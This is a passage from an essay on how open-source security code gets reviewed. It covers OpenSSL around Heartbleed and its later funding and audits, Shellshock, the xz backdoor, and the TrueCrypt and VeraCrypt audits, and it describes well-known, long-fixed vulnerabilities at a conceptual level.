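Records of reviews avoid the problems of self-reports. Many open projects have a second developer check each change before accepting it, and the code-hosting site keeps a record. *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (2022) uses these records to measure review of the most downloaded packages in four large public collections. In 52.5 percent of updates, developers had reviewed only part of the new code. Only 9 percent of packages had every update in the dataset fully reviewed.

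*Trusting code in the wild* (2024) covers packages for the Rust programming language and counts 2,891 developers who had reviewed at least one change. Its definition of review is generous and includes any change merged by a developer other than its author. In both studies, review means that a second developer probably looked at the change, perhaps only to see whether it worked. These records would not include an outsider who later searched the published code for flaws.

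Rust programmers also have cargo-crev, which revives much of the Sardonix idea. A user reviews a package and publishes a cryptographically signed verdict. Others choose which reviewers to trust, and can then also use verdicts from people those reviewers trust. Crev's documentation calls this a web of trust. The signature shows who approved which version, which solves part of the problem of knowing whether to trust a clean verdict.

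Coverage has been patchy even for cargo-crev's own dependencies. One count covered the 321 packages it relied on and included most of the known reviews. Of these packages, 87 (27 percent) had a passing review of the version in use, 113 had passed only in an older version, and two had passed only in a newer one. Nobody had reviewed the other 119. Outdated reviews are a particular problem for volunteers because somebody has to read at least the changes in each new release.

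Companies have given more support to a similar tool, cargo-vet, which checks that someone a project trusts has audited each outside package it uses. Cargo-vet had roughly 2,000 downloads a week in early 2025, according to Lib.rs, while the volunteer tool, cargo-crev, had 851 a week in 2026, according to depscope. Downloads are a poor measure of reviewing, though, since one automated system can download a tool many times without anyone reading any code.

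The two tools differ more in who has to review the code. Google aims to have audits of all the outside Rust code used in ChromeOS, its laptop operating system, but its engineers still have a backlog. An engineer who wants to add a package has a practical reason to audit it, because the import script won't finish successfully until the package passes cargo-vet's checks. Google publishes its audits, so other projects can use work Google has paid for.

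ChromeOS can share its own audits more easily than it can use those from outside Google. It requires Google employees to review imported packages, so it can't automatically accept outsiders' audits, however good they are. This requirement gets packages reviewed that a volunteer might never choose, but it doesn't make the reviewers interested in the code. The ChromeOS instructions include a shortcut for engineers who only want to know how to "placate the tool".

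## OpenSSL before and after it was funded

Sardonix had no money for reviewers, so its failure can't show what money would have changed. OpenSSL's history is better evidence of the effect of funding. Before April 2014, hardly anybody paid for the library's upkeep, although much of the internet depended on it. The Heartbleed flaw became public that month, and within weeks some of the world's largest technology companies agreed to pay for developers and an audit.

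### A missing length check

OpenSSL's heartbeat feature lets each computer on an idle encrypted connection check that the other is still there. One computer sends a short message, and the other has to send the same text back. Kuruvilla explains that the message contains the text, called the payload, and a number giving the payload's length.

Suppose a browser sends the payload "bird". The whole message is 23 bytes long, with one byte for the type of message, two for the stated length, four for the payload and 16 of padding. The stated length is 4, so the server copies four bytes from its memory, starting at the "b", and sends them back.

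An attacker sends the same 23 bytes but states a length of 500. The vulnerable versions of OpenSSL do not compare the stated length with the size of the message received, so the server copies 500 bytes, starting at the "b". It sends back "bird", the 16 bytes of padding and the next 480 bytes in its memory, which could include another user's password or the secret key with which the website proves its identity. One heartbeat could leak up to 64 kilobytes, and an attacker could send as many as they liked. According to Codenomicon's *The Heartbleed Bug*, an attack left no trace in the server's logs.

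The missing check is one line of code, which Kaminsky (2014) quoted in a blog post. It adds 1, 2, the stated length and 16, and compares the total with the real size of the message. For the honest browser, the total is 23, which matches. For the attacker, it is 519, which exceeds the real size, so the server ignores the message.

Schneier (2014) recounts in *The Human Side of Heartbleed* that Robin Seggelmann, a German graduate student, wrote the heartbeat code as an unpaid volunteer and that a British consultant approved it. The flaw entered OpenSSL in December 2011 and reached users in March 2012. By the time the team fixed it on 7 April 2014, the faulty code had been open for anyone to read for about 27 months.

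Schneier wrote that thousands of large companies used OpenSSL for free and that none took the time to review the code after its release. But Steve Marquess, who handled OpenSSL's money, argued in an essay reprinted by Zeus News that many security researchers had examined the code very closely, as their papers and flaw reports showed. He wrote that any of them would have been proud to find this bug.

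They may both be partly right. Academics had published several clever attacks on encrypted web traffic in the preceding years, but Heartbleed involved no interesting cryptography, as the cryptographer Matthew Green noted in *Attack of the week OpenSSL Heartbleed* (2014). It was a mundane mistake in a minor feature, where researchers seeking a publishable attack had little reason to look.

Automated tools missed Heartbleed too. Wheeler (2014), in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, reviewed the main commercial programs that scan source code for flaws and concluded that they wouldn't have caught it in normal use, because OpenSSL's code was too convoluted for them to analyze. He found one existing tool that could have caught it, an obscure open-source program called CQual++. OpenSSL's ordinary tests would probably not have helped, because most test suites check what a program does with correct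 input. So a lack of review doesn't fully explain the long delay. But a human reader did eventually spot the flaw, and Kaminsky thought this should not have taken a brilliant researcher and so many years when the length field was in plain sight.

### Who paid the people who found it

Neel Mehta, a security engineer at Google, found Heartbleed around 21 March 2014 and reported it to OpenSSL on 1 April. Engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish company that sold security testing tools, found it independently a day or two later.

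Codenomicon engineers Antti Karjalainen and Riku Hietamäki were adding a feature to one of the company's products, not reviewing OpenSSL, according to Business Insider's *How A Group Of Engineers Uncovered The Biggest Bug*. When they tried the feature on the heartbeat function, one reply was unusually large. A second test confirmed that the server was sending out the contents of its memory.

Mehta was deliberately looking for flaws. In an interview reported in *How Google engineer Neel Mehta uncovered the Heartbleed security bug* (2014), he described going through OpenSSL's encryption code line by line, which he called laborious. It is less clear whether Google paid him for this work. A New Scientist article carried in LinuxSecurity's *Why a hacker got paid for finding the Heartbleed bug* attributed the discovery to an engineer working in his spare time. Evans (2014), who had led the volunteer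 Linux Security Audit Project in 1998 and now worked at Google, wrote that interested employees spent some of their time on research that made the internet safer, and that this "part-time research" had led to Heartbleed. His account seems more reliable because he was describing his own company's practice. It implies that Google paid Mehta for the review and gave him unusual freedom to choose its subject.

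Either way, nobody had commissioned Mehta to review OpenSSL. He received a $15,000 bounty afterwards and donated it to the Freedom of the Press Foundation. Google set up Project Zero, a full-time team to look for flaws in widely used software, whoever owned it, so it evidently thought such work too valuable to leave to people's spare time.

Mehta started looking after researchers had found serious flaws in Apple's code for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and in GnuTLS, another open library. He sensed that such discoveries were speeding up and became curious about other TLS code. Two teams then found a 27-month-old flaw within about two weeks of each other. Interest in this kind of code was therefore rising before anyone offered OpenSSL a grant.

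### What OpenSSL lived on

News reports after Heartbleed often mentioned that OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations. ACM Queue estimated that this would buy around 20 hours of a good programmer's time. At the $250 an hour that OpenSSL's own developers charged for consulting, it would buy eight. The Register (2014) put the size of the code at 429,699 lines. At an assumed rate of 100 lines an hour, one reviewer would need about 4,300 hours, or more than two years of full-time work, to read all of it once.

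Donations were a tiny part of OpenSSL's income. Marquess explained that the foundation he ran also sold support contracts and consulting, though it had never taken in more than $1 million in a year. Vinyl Cache's *Raking in the dough on Free and Open Source Software* gives a figure of about €700,000 for the year before Heartbleed. One developer, Stephen Henson, worked on OpenSSL full time and lived on the contract work.

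Customers paid OpenSSL for new features, help with their own unusual systems, or a US government certification known as FIPS 140-2. Marquess wrote that the certification work did nothing for OpenSSL's overall quality and arguably harmed it. Customers almost never paid for code review or routine maintenance, so more income of the same kind would have produced more features without more review. OpenSSL also had about $100,000 in signed contracts that none of its developers had time to work on.

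Donations from users after Heartbleed didn't fill the gap either. Around 200 people gave a total of about $9,000 in one week, mostly in amounts of $5 or $10, which would pay for 36 hours of work at OpenSSL's rate. Marquess thought OpenSSL needed at least six full-time developers and that the companies and governments that took it for granted should pay for them.

### The Core Infrastructure Initiative

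The companies responded quickly. On 24 April 2014 the Linux Foundation announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative (CII), a shared fund for open projects that the internet relied on. Its first twelve backers included Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, Intel and Microsoft. Adobe, Bloomberg, HP, Huawei and Salesforce had joined by the end of May (Linux Foundation, 2014). By then CII had raised $5.4 million, its director told eWEEK, but he wouldn't say how much each project would get (*Linux Foundation's CII Funds Efforts to Prevent the Next Heartbleed*, 2014). OpenForum Europe later described an initial pool of almost $4 million from 19 companies.

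This is the kind of cost-sharing that the bank and the shops in Varian's model couldn't arrange by themselves. It raised enough to pay two full-time developers for three years and to commission a security audit. Free riding continued, since fewer than 20 companies paid and thousands more used the code.

The two developers were Henson and Andy Polyakov, according to the Linux Foundation's *Answering the call for Werner Kochs everywhere*. Both were already key members of the team. Henson was already working on OpenSSL full time, so funding him didn't add a developer, though it probably freed the hours he had been spending on customers' features. CII also paid for the team's first meeting in 15 years, where they drafted their first security policy and release plan.

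Two people did most of the work on OpenSSL before Heartbleed. Donations paid for two more developers, and by December 2014 the team had fifteen members, four of them funded full time.

CII's money was always meant to be temporary. According to OpenSSL (2023), the project tried several other sources of income before settling on selling support contracts. By August 2023 it had just over 70 contracts, which paid for eight full-time staff.

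### Counting the changes

The most detailed study of what happened next is by Walden (2020), in *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*. He counted the vulnerabilities that OpenSSL had published up to the end of 2019:

| | Before 2014 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | 64 | 91 | 22 |
| Per year | 4.0 | 30.3 | 7.3 |
| Average severity (out of 10) | 5.6 | 5.3 | 4.2 |

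People found 91 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL from 2014 to 2016, more than in the previous sixteen years. Only five were in code written after Heartbleed, so the increase didn't come from the code suddenly getting worse. The other 86 were in code that had been public, some of it for many years, while OpenSSL was one of the most widely used security libraries in the world. This is strong evidence that popularity alone doesn't get code reviewed.

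The first column slightly exaggerates the contrast. OpenSSL only started listing vulnerabilities in 2002, so the first four of the sixteen years add nothing to the count. Without those years, the average is 5.3 vulnerabilities a year. In the last four years before Heartbleed it was 7.0, almost the same as in 2017–2019.

Walden thinks the similarity between those last two figures shows how little such counts mean, since they also depend on how hard people look for flaws. The later flaws were also milder, with an average severity of 4.2, against 5.5 in the four years before Heartbleed. Some of the fall after 2016 may have come from people losing interest, but automated testing ran throughout the later period, which makes this less likely to be the main reason.

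Walden also measured the code itself and the amount of work going into it. Here he used a regression discontinuity design, a statistical method that looks for a sudden break in a trend. The equation is:

y = α + τD + β₁(t − c) + β₂D(t − c) + ε

In this equation, y is whatever he was measuring in month t, such as the number of commits (recorded changes to the code), and c is the month of the suspected break. D is 0 before month c and 1 from then on. The first line has a slope of β₁ and a level of α at the break, where the line jumps by τ and its slope changes by β₂. ε is the monthly variation that the lines don't explain. If nothing happened in month c, τ and β₂ should be close to zero.

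Walden compared monthly commits and contributors in the 50 months before and the 50 months after April 2014. Commits rose from about 46 a month to about 169, and the number of people contributing each month rose from 7 to about 21. Over OpenSSL's whole history, 51 people made commits before Heartbleed and 554 made them afterwards. About 60 percent of the newcomers had made only one commit by the end of 2019.

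For the code measures, he set the break at February 2015 and used 25 months of data on each side. The code shrank by 10.8 percent at that point, partly because the team deleted support for obsolete computers and old, insecure protocols. Functions got shorter, and two standard measures of complexity fell by about 7 percent.

These results are less rigorous than the method makes them seem. Walden first picked February 2015 by looking for where the lines jumped on his graphs, so it isn't surprising that the regression found a jump there. He did have independent grounds for the date, because the team had reformatted all of its code that month. But one of the most dramatic results, a fall in the deepest nesting of instructions within other instructions from 13 levels to 7, came that same month. Reformatting code doesn't change what it does, so the drop may reflect the measuring tool more than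 any change in safety.

The changes in how the team worked are easier to interpret. From July 2014 a core team member had to review and approve every change, and from 2017 two people had to. The number of automated tests rose from 42 in the version with Heartbleed to 152 in version 1.1.1. In a talk, Salz (2017), a member of the team, listed the second review among the improvements but admitted that the team was still working on it. Heartbleed had passed a review by one team member, so requiring one would not necessarily have stopped it.

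### The commissioned audits

The Open Crypto Audit Project, a non-profit first set up to audit the disk-encryption program TrueCrypt, organised CII's 2015 audit. NCC Group (2015), a security company, announced that its cryptography specialists would do the work. They examined the unfinished code of the next major version, 1.1.0, in two phases. They first read and fuzzed much of the cryptographic library, then concentrated on the TLS code, which the OpenSSL team had just reorganised.

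OpenSSL (2016) published the results in December of the following year. The audit found no flaw of moderate or higher severity in any version already released. Walden, who read the same reports, counted two possible ways to run an attacker's code, two possible ways to crash or overload a program, and several lesser issues. But he found only one published vulnerability credited to the audit team. It is apparently CVE-2016-2181, which let an attacker disrupt connections that used a variant of TLS.

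Auditors were credited with finding only one of 91 vulnerabilities in three years. OpenSSL explains the low number by saying that many of their findings couldn't have become CVEs. Some were in unreleased code, so the team fixed them before the release. Others could cause harm only if a programmer misused the library, or were suggestions for making the code more robust.

Some of those suggestions went well beyond single bugs. The auditors noticed that OpenSSL still assembled outgoing messages by moving bytes manually, which had led to one of their findings. In response, the team wrote a new set of functions that can't overrun the space set aside for a message, and moved all the TLS code to them. This may have prevented an unknown number of flaws.

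The audit also missed a high-severity flaw in how OpenSSL handled one kind of TLS request. Shi Lei, who worked for the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, reported it in August 2016. An attacker could send the request repeatedly until the server ran out of memory. The flaw affected version 1.1.0, whose TLS code the auditors had examined the year before, as well as older versions. The agreed scope may not have included the function at fault, so it is hard to call this a failure of the auditors, but users who had heard that "the TLS code" had passed an audit would have been too confident in it.

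OSTIF paid for a second audit before version 1.1.1 was released. Two engineers from Quarkslab, a French security company, spent a total of 60 working days on it, concentrating on OpenSSL's new support for TLS 1.3 and its rewritten random number generator (Quarkslab, 2019). According to Walden, they found two denial-of-service flaws early enough for the team to fix them before the release, so no user of a finished version was exposed.

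In September 2019, eight months after Quarkslab's final report, OpenSSL disclosed a flaw in the same random number generator. When a program split into two copies, the generator was supposed to stop them from producing the same "random" numbers, but this protection was off by default. Matt Caswell, an OpenSSL developer, found the flaw. Its severity was low, partly because a precise clock reading also went into the numbers. A much worse flaw in the TLS 1.3 code became public in April 2020, but the auditors couldn't have caught it because OpenSSL had only introduced it the previous September.

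OSTIF arranged another audit, by the security company Trail of Bits, with money from Alpha-Omega, a fund run by OpenSSF. The audit dealt mainly with the cryptographic library, which Quarkslab had covered only in part. OpenSSL (2024) published the results.

### Who found the other flaws

If the auditors account for so few of the published vulnerabilities, somebody else must have found the rest. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities* names the finders and sometimes their employers. From January 2019 to August 2021 it has 17 entries:

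| Finder credited | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Person or team with a named company | 6 |
| Team of academics | 3 |
| OpenSSL developer | 1 |
| OSS-Fuzz (Google's automated testing service) with an individual researcher | 1 |
| Individual with no employer named | 6 |

The companies were Google (twice), Akamai, Nokia, Ronomon and Trustwave. So just over half of the credits went to people who probably did the work as part of a job, although a company name doesn't prove it. The six credits without an employer belong to five people, who may have been unpaid or may not have mentioned an employer. None of the 17 credits went to a commissioned audit.

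The sample is small and starts after the large rise in discoveries, but scattered evidence from the earlier period fits it. Shi Lei's team at Qihoo 360 found eight of the fourteen flaws that OpenSSL fixed in September 2016, according to 360 Total Security's *High-severity OpenSSL vulnerabilities discovered by 360GearTeam* (2016). In March 2015 a Google developer reported a memory flaw in the code that reads certificate dates, and three days later a small independent effort reported it too, according to The Fuzzing Project's *Out of bounds read in OpenSSL function X509_cmp_time*. As with Heartbleed, two people independently found the same old flaw at almost the same time, which suggests that attackers who looked then could have found it as well.

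### Was it the money?

Walden's figures show that OpenSSL changed a great deal after Heartbleed, but they can't show why. Within the same few months, the project gained CII's money, worldwide publicity, many new contributors, and competition from two forks, or separately developed copies of its code: LibreSSL, started by OpenBSD's developers, and BoringSSL, published by Google. Any of these might have helped, and a regression that detects a jump in April 2014 can't separate their effects.

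Publicity and the reviewers' own employers seem to have mattered more than the grant in finding flaws. CII didn't pay Qihoo 360 or Google to look at OpenSSL. The forks probably helped too, because people who maintain a copy of the code have to read the original. David Benjamin, who works on BoringSSL, found a high-severity flaw in OpenSSL in 2020, and Ingo Schwarze, an OpenBSD developer, found a moderate one in 2021.

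From 2006, OpenSSL had access to Coverity, a commercial tool that scans code for mistakes. Walden found commits up to January 2009 that mention fixing problems Coverity reported, then none until 5 May 2014. That was four weeks after Heartbleed became public and more than three weeks before CII announced its grant to OpenSSL. The timing is also a small clue that alarm over Heartbleed, rather than funding, got someone to read Coverity's reports again.

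The case for money is stronger for the work that follows a report of a flaw. OpenSSL had almost 1,500 unresolved issues at the time of Heartbleed. A surge of outside reports would have helped little, and might have done harm, if two overworked people had still been the only ones available to handle them. OpenSSL had four high-severity flaws in its first year with a security policy, and OpenSSL (2015) described how the team would drop everything else when such a report came in. People can do that much more easily if it is their job.

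The timing of the big code clean-up also fits the idea that money caused it. It started ten months after Heartbleed, when the team had spent some time hiring people and agreeing on rules. The clean-up involved reformatting old files and writing tests, the sort of work that contributors to open projects say in surveys they don't enjoy. But even here the grant wasn't the only source of labour. In December 2014, only four of the fifteen team members had full-time funding. Rich Salz, who helped reorganise OpenSSL's working methods, was employed by Akamai, whose business depends on encrypted web traffic.

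Walden planned to compare OpenSSL with BoringSSL and GnuTLS, which would be a better test. GnuTLS had a serious and well-publicised flaw in March 2014, but it wasn't among the first projects CII funded. If discoveries of flaws in GnuTLS also rose sharply while its backlog and old code stayed as they were, that would support the view that publicity leads people to find flaws and funding gets them dealt with. For now, this view is only a plausible reading of one project's history.

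All this attention did not rid the code of vulnerabilities. OpenSSL disclosed at least twelve more in two weeks of November 2026, all of low severity. Most were in newer features, but two also affect version 1.0.2, released in January 2015. The review that followed Heartbleed and every audit since probably missed those two.

### Shellshock and xz

OpenSSL's neglect wasn't unusual. In September 2014, five months after Heartbleed, a flaw called Shellshock became public. It was in Bash, the program that interprets typed commands on most Linux computers. Bash can store pieces of code in named text settings, and if someone added a command after the end of that code, Bash would run the command. Some web servers copied text from visitors into these settings, so a stranger could take over such a server by sending it the right text. Mehta thought Shellshock was worse than Heartbleed.

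The flaw had been in Bash for about 25 years, roughly ten times as long as Heartbleed had been in OpenSSL. A single volunteer, Chet Ramey, had maintained Bash for most of that time. Stéphane Chazelas, an open-source developer, found the flaw, and the same bounty scheme that had rewarded Mehta later paid $20,000 for it. Within days of the announcement, other researchers, including some at Google, found several more flaws in the same part of Bash. No grant could have caused that so quickly, so this is good evidence that publicity alone can prompt many people to review code.

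The backdoor in the compression tool xz, which became public in March 2024, was different because somebody put it there on purpose. A contributor using the name Jia Tan did useful work on xz for more than two years. Its only maintainer, Lasse Collin, was unpaid and had said publicly that he was struggling to keep up. Other accounts, possibly controlled by the same attacker, pressed him to accept help. Jia Tan became a second maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a hidden way into computers that accept remote logins.

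Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it about five weeks later. He was measuring the speed of a database when he noticed logins taking half a second longer than they should, and he investigated until he found the reason. Like the engineers at Codenomicon, he was a salaried expert who had been testing something else.

Reading xz's public code would not have been enough to reveal the backdoor. Jia Tan had disguised most of it as test data, and the instructions that activated it were only in the packaged release, not in the public repository where people usually read the code. An auditor hired to review the repository could easily have missed it. A salary for Collin, or for a vetted second maintainer, might have done more good, because Jia Tan gained access by offering free help that Collin needed.

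## The TrueCrypt audit, and what paid reviewers miss

OpenSSL's code kept changing between its audits, so it is often hard to tell whether an auditor missed a flaw or never had the chance to see it. TrueCrypt, a free program for encrypting disks, is a better test. Its developers had released their last full version, 7.1a, before the auditing started. A Google researcher, a German research institute and two hired teams then searched the same code within two years.

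TrueCrypt turns a disk, or one large file, into an encrypted volume. Once the user types the password, the volume appears as an ordinary drive with its own letter. A thief who steals the computer while it is switched off gets only scrambled data.

### Public code by anonymous authors

In October 2013 the cryptographer Matthew Green and Kenn White asked the public to pay for an audit of TrueCrypt. White did most of the organising. Leaked documents had recently shown that the US National Security Agency was tampering with encryption software. Green pointed out on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2013), that nobody knew who had written TrueCrypt, although many people trusted it with company secrets. Schneier was using it on the computer where he read the leaked documents.

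TrueCrypt had been public since 2004, and a few people had examined parts of it. *Defeating Encrypted and Deniable File Systems* (Czeskis, St. Hilaire and colleagues, 2008) studied its hidden volumes, which let a user deny that some data exists. A reader of Green's blog mentioned that the French security agency had certified version 6.0a. In 2011 the team behind a privacy-focused version of Ubuntu Linux published *Security Analysis of TrueCrypt 7.0a with an Attack on the Keyfile Algorithm*. But White told donors in *The TrueCrypt Audit* that nobody had done a complete analysis of the program's cryptography.

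Several things probably discouraged people from reviewing TrueCrypt. No known company stood behind it that might have paid for an audit. Its unusual licence kept it out of Debian, Red Hat and most other free operating systems, so their developers had less reason to read the code. The code was also unpleasant to work on. The auditors later found few comments and many outdated functions, and building the Windows version required a Microsoft compiler from 1993. In Diekmann's terms, reviewing TrueCrypt took a lot of effort, and every user could hope that somebody else had already done it.

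White's crowdfunding page raised $46,420 from 1,296 backers, against a goal of $25,000. By 20 December the total from all sources was $62,104 and 32.6 bitcoins from 1,434 donors, according to Cryptography Engineering's *an update on truecrypt* (2013). Green later put the total at more than $70,000. The Open Technology Fund, which the US government funds, also paid for some of the auditors' time. By comparison, OpenSSL's users gave only about $9,000 in the week after Heartbleed. The TrueCrypt appeal ran for longer, but it also promised donors one specific product.

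Green had asked experts to donate time as well as money, but one commenter who wanted to help with the audit complained that he could find instructions only for donating money. Most Windows users downloaded TrueCrypt ready to run, and they could have learned little from the published source code if the developers had secretly built the download from something else. An outside researcher named de Carnavalet worked out how to rebuild the Windows program from the source and showed that the download matched the published code, as Threatpost's *One TrueCrypt Audit Grows, Another Gives Encryption Tool an Initial OK* reported. Without this work, the auditors could have spent the donors' money on reading the wrong code.

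### Phase I: the driver and the bootloader

The organisers hired iSEC Partners, a security company owned by NCC Group. Two of its engineers finished the first phase in February 2014 and described it in *TrueCrypt Security Assessment* (Junestam and Guigo, 2014). They covered the setup process, the bootloader (which asks for the password before Windows starts) and the Windows driver (which runs with full control of the computer). They left out the cryptography, hidden volumes and the Mac and Linux versions.

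The auditors reported 11 findings and rated four medium, four low and three informational. They found no sign of a deliberate backdoor, but thought the code fell below the usual standard for secure software.

One of the medium-severity findings was about guessing passwords. TrueCrypt turns a password into a key by scrambling it in 1,000 or 2,000 successive rounds. The owner waits for this once, but a thief has to repeat it for every guess. Suppose a thief's hardware can do a billion rounds per second and the password is one of a trillion equally likely ones. At 1,000 rounds per guess, the thief can try a million passwords a second and get through all of them in less than 12 days. NIST recommends 10 million rounds for critical keys, according to *Security Analysis of TrueCrypt* (Baluda, Fuchs and colleagues, 2015). At that setting, the same search would take more than 300 years. The auditors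 suggested letting users choose a higher number of rounds.

### The developers quit

In late May 2014, a few months after iSEC's engineers finished, TrueCrypt's developers abandoned it without notice. Their website warned that the program "may contain unfixed security issues" and told users to switch to BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption. Years later, Böck noted in *The secret TrueCrypt security audit* that it was still unclear which issues they meant.

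TrueCrypt's developers had abandoned it, so fixing the auditors' findings fell to the developers of forks, mainly VeraCrypt and CipherShed. The shutdown also upset the plans for the audit's second phase, which would have been partly a test of volunteer review. Green had intended to crowdsource the review of the cryptography, under the security researcher Thomas Ptacek and others, but the organisers now wondered whether an abandoned program was worth the volunteers' time. They eventually hired NCC Group instead and accepted a flexible start date to get a lower price, as Green explained in Cryptography Engineering's *Another update on the Truecrypt audit* (2015). The volunteers never got a proper chance, so it would be unfair to count this as a failure of volunteer review like Sardonix.

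### Phase II: the cryptography

Three engineers completed the second phase in March 2015 and reported it in *TrueCrypt Cryptographic Review* (Balducci, Devlin and Ritter, 2015). They concentrated on the main encryption code, the creation of keys and the reading of volume headers, the small blocks of data that TrueCrypt needs to open a volume. They again left out hidden volumes, along with older modes and less popular ciphers. They reported four findings: two of high severity, one of low severity and one whose severity they could not determine. None let an attacker read a volume in ordinary use.

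One high-severity finding concerned the random numbers that go into a volume's master key. TrueCrypt gets some of these by calling a Windows function that also tries to open a personal store for the user's keys, which TrueCrypt doesn't need. On some centrally managed company computers, Windows can't create the store, so the whole call fails. TrueCrypt then continues without a warning and makes the key from weaker sources, such as the mouse position, the time since Windows started and the amount of memory in use. An attacker who could guess enough of these might be able to find the key. The auditors recommended telling Windows that no store is needed, and stopping with an error if the call still fails. Green wrote on Cryptography Engineering that the weaker sources were probably good enough to protect people, but he called the design bad. The other high-severity finding was that an attacker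 running code on the same computer might work out a key by timing encryption.

We can learn more about volunteer review from the low-severity finding. TrueCrypt lets users protect a volume with secret files, called keyfiles, as well as a password. It calculates 64 numbers from each file and adds them to 64 running totals, each of which wraps around to zero at 256. If the user's file contributes 200 to one of the totals, an attacker who knows that file can craft another that contributes 56, bringing the total to zero. If the attacker does this for all 64 totals and gets the user to add the crafted file, the keyfiles no longer add any protection.

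Balducci and colleagues had already written up this flaw when they learned that the Ubuntu team had published it in 2011. Nobody had hired that team to audit TrueCrypt, but it found one of the four flaws years before the paid experts did, and the flaw remained unfixed even after it was published.

### Two flaws in code the auditors had read

In September 2015, six months after the second report, James Forshaw of Google's Project Zero reported two flaws in TrueCrypt's Windows driver. He explained the more serious one in a blog post (Forshaw, 2015).

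Windows treats a drive letter such as C: as a link to a disk. Each user has a private set of links, and all users share another set. When a program looks up a letter, Windows checks the user's private set first and then the shared one. When a program creates a link, Windows puts it in that user's private set.

An attacker with an ordinary account first puts an object named "C:" that isn't a signpost in their private set. They then ask TrueCrypt to open a volume as drive C:. TrueCrypt checks whether the letter is taken by trying to open the letter's signpost. This fails because the object is the wrong type, and TrueCrypt treats any failure as a sign that the letter is free. The attacker quickly removes the decoy so that TrueCrypt can create its own signpost.

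Next, the attacker deletes that private signpost and closes the volume in TrueCrypt. TrueCrypt looks for a C: signpost to delete, finds none in the private set and deletes the shared one. Finally, the attacker makes Windows treat the shared set as the attacker's private one and opens the volume again. Drive C: now leads to the attacker's volume for every user and for the Windows services that have full control of the computer. Those services will run whatever programs the attacker has put there.

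This was within the scope of Phase I, which Junestam and Guigo had listed as including the Windows driver and, specifically, ways for a local user to gain kernel privileges. Forshaw tweeted that the audit had "reviewed this specific code", but added that such flaws are easy to miss in Windows drivers, which he called "complex beasts" (tweet reproduced in Cyber Defense Magazine).

The auditors had come close to finding the faulty drive-letter check. Four of their 11 findings were in the same file. One was about a Windows function that opens files without checking the user's permissions, and they advised TrueCrypt's developers to review every call to functions of that family, including one in the drive-letter check. Following the advice would have led somebody to the right line, although the missing permission check wasn't what made this attack work. But the developers quit a few months after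 the report, without releasing another full version.

Forshaw had a good explanation for the miss. Almost every Windows driver creates a signpost when it starts, using the same function as TrueCrypt. This is safe because at startup the driver runs inside a special system process that ordinary users can't influence. A developer or auditor who has seen the function used safely hundreds of times may well assume, wrongly, that the function itself guards against abuse.

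The Spanish security agency INCIBE gives this flaw a high severity score, 7.8 out of 10, in *CVE-2015-7358* (2017). But the flaw didn't help a thief decrypt a stolen disk, which is what most people used TrueCrypt to prevent. The second flaw was closer to TrueCrypt's purpose because it let one user of a computer get into encrypted volumes that another user had open, according to GCVE's *CVE-2015-7359* (2017). VeraCrypt's developers fixed both flaws in version 1.15, which was out by the end of September, according to CIO's *Newly found TrueCrypt flaw allows full system compromise* (2015), but people who kept using TrueCrypt never got a fix.

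### The German studies

Germany's information security agency, the BSI, had approved a product called Trusted Disk that contained TrueCrypt code, so it paid the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology to analyse TrueCrypt. Baluda and colleagues published the results in November 2015.

They compared TrueCrypt's encryption with other implementations and found no errors. They also rechecked all 15 findings from the two audits and thought only one was a serious threat in practice. One of the less serious findings, by Junestam and Guigo, was that the code for unpacking the bootloader could write outside its allotted memory. To exploit this, an attacker would have to replace the packed bootloader on the disk, but anyone who can do that can put malicious code in the replacement without using the flaw.

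The Fraunhofer team found a new weakness in how the Linux version collected random numbers, which the first phase had excluded. The weakness apparently mattered only in unusual circumstances. The team also ran three automated code scanners on TrueCrypt, and every potentially critical warning they investigated was a false alarm. One scanner, Coverity, found none of iSEC's 11 findings, although it couldn't read the bootloader because of the very old compiler. At least in 2015, such tools could not replace an auditor on code like this.

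The team seems to have missed Forshaw's flaws too. Its members had worked on TrueCrypt for about six months, so they must have been well into the job when he reported the flaws. Yet Paderborn University's *Releasing our in-depth Security Analysis of TrueCrypt* (2015), a post by a team member, describes the flaws as previously unknown.

The BSI had paid for an earlier audit, in which the companies Sirrix and Escrypt examined TrueCrypt in great detail in 2010. One part of their report, FragDenStaat's *Untersuchung TrueCrypt* (2010), is 114 pages long. The BSI told Böck that it had tried to pass the results to TrueCrypt's developers but that they weren't interested. It kept the report to itself until people requested it under Germany's freedom of information law in 2019.

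Böck read the BSI's report and found bugs that nobody had ever fixed in TrueCrypt or VeraCrypt. In one, the program starts another program using a list with room for 32 entries. It accepts up to 31 arguments but also adds the other program's name and an end marker, so the list can reach 33 entries, and the last one overwrites whatever comes next in memory. The report also listed many places where the program failed to wipe traces of keys from memory. Junestam and Guigo later found a few examples of the same general problem, and Balducci and colleagues didn't try to list them all because they had too little time. They could have started from the German list if the BSI had published it.

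VeraCrypt's developer, Mounir Idrassi, told Böck that he hadn't known about the 2010 report and that the BSI had never contacted him. The auditors had done what the BSI paid them to do, but for nine years their work barely helped the people who used the code.

### VeraCrypt

In 2016 the non-profit OSTIF had Quarkslab audit VeraCrypt. The auditors reported eight critical issues, three medium ones and 15 that were low or informational. Some of the worst problems were in code that VeraCrypt had added since it split from TrueCrypt, which included a new bootloader and new ciphers, so the TrueCrypt auditors had not missed all eight critical issues. An audit of one version offers little assurance about code added later.

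Fraunhofer later studied VeraCrypt for the BSI as well. The researchers found no significant security problems in its basic functions and no weaknesses in its encryption algorithms, but they criticised its error-prone programming, according to a German press release carried by idw. Junestam and Guigo had made much the same complaint about TrueCrypt.

### Experiments with known flaws

Nobody knows how many flaws TrueCrypt 7.1a contains, so it's impossible to work out what share of them the auditors found. Researchers can measure such a share in an experiment, where they know in advance which flaws are in the code.

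In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven. More experienced developers weren't reliably better, and reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. Maintainers who hire the most productive reviewers may therefore also get the most false alarms.

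Like auditors, these reviewers were paid and knew they were looking for security flaws. But they were developers reviewing a web application, not specialists in Windows drivers or cryptography, so their success rate is a poor estimate of iSEC's. The experiment is better evidence that one competent-looking reviewer is not enough, even for a small program.

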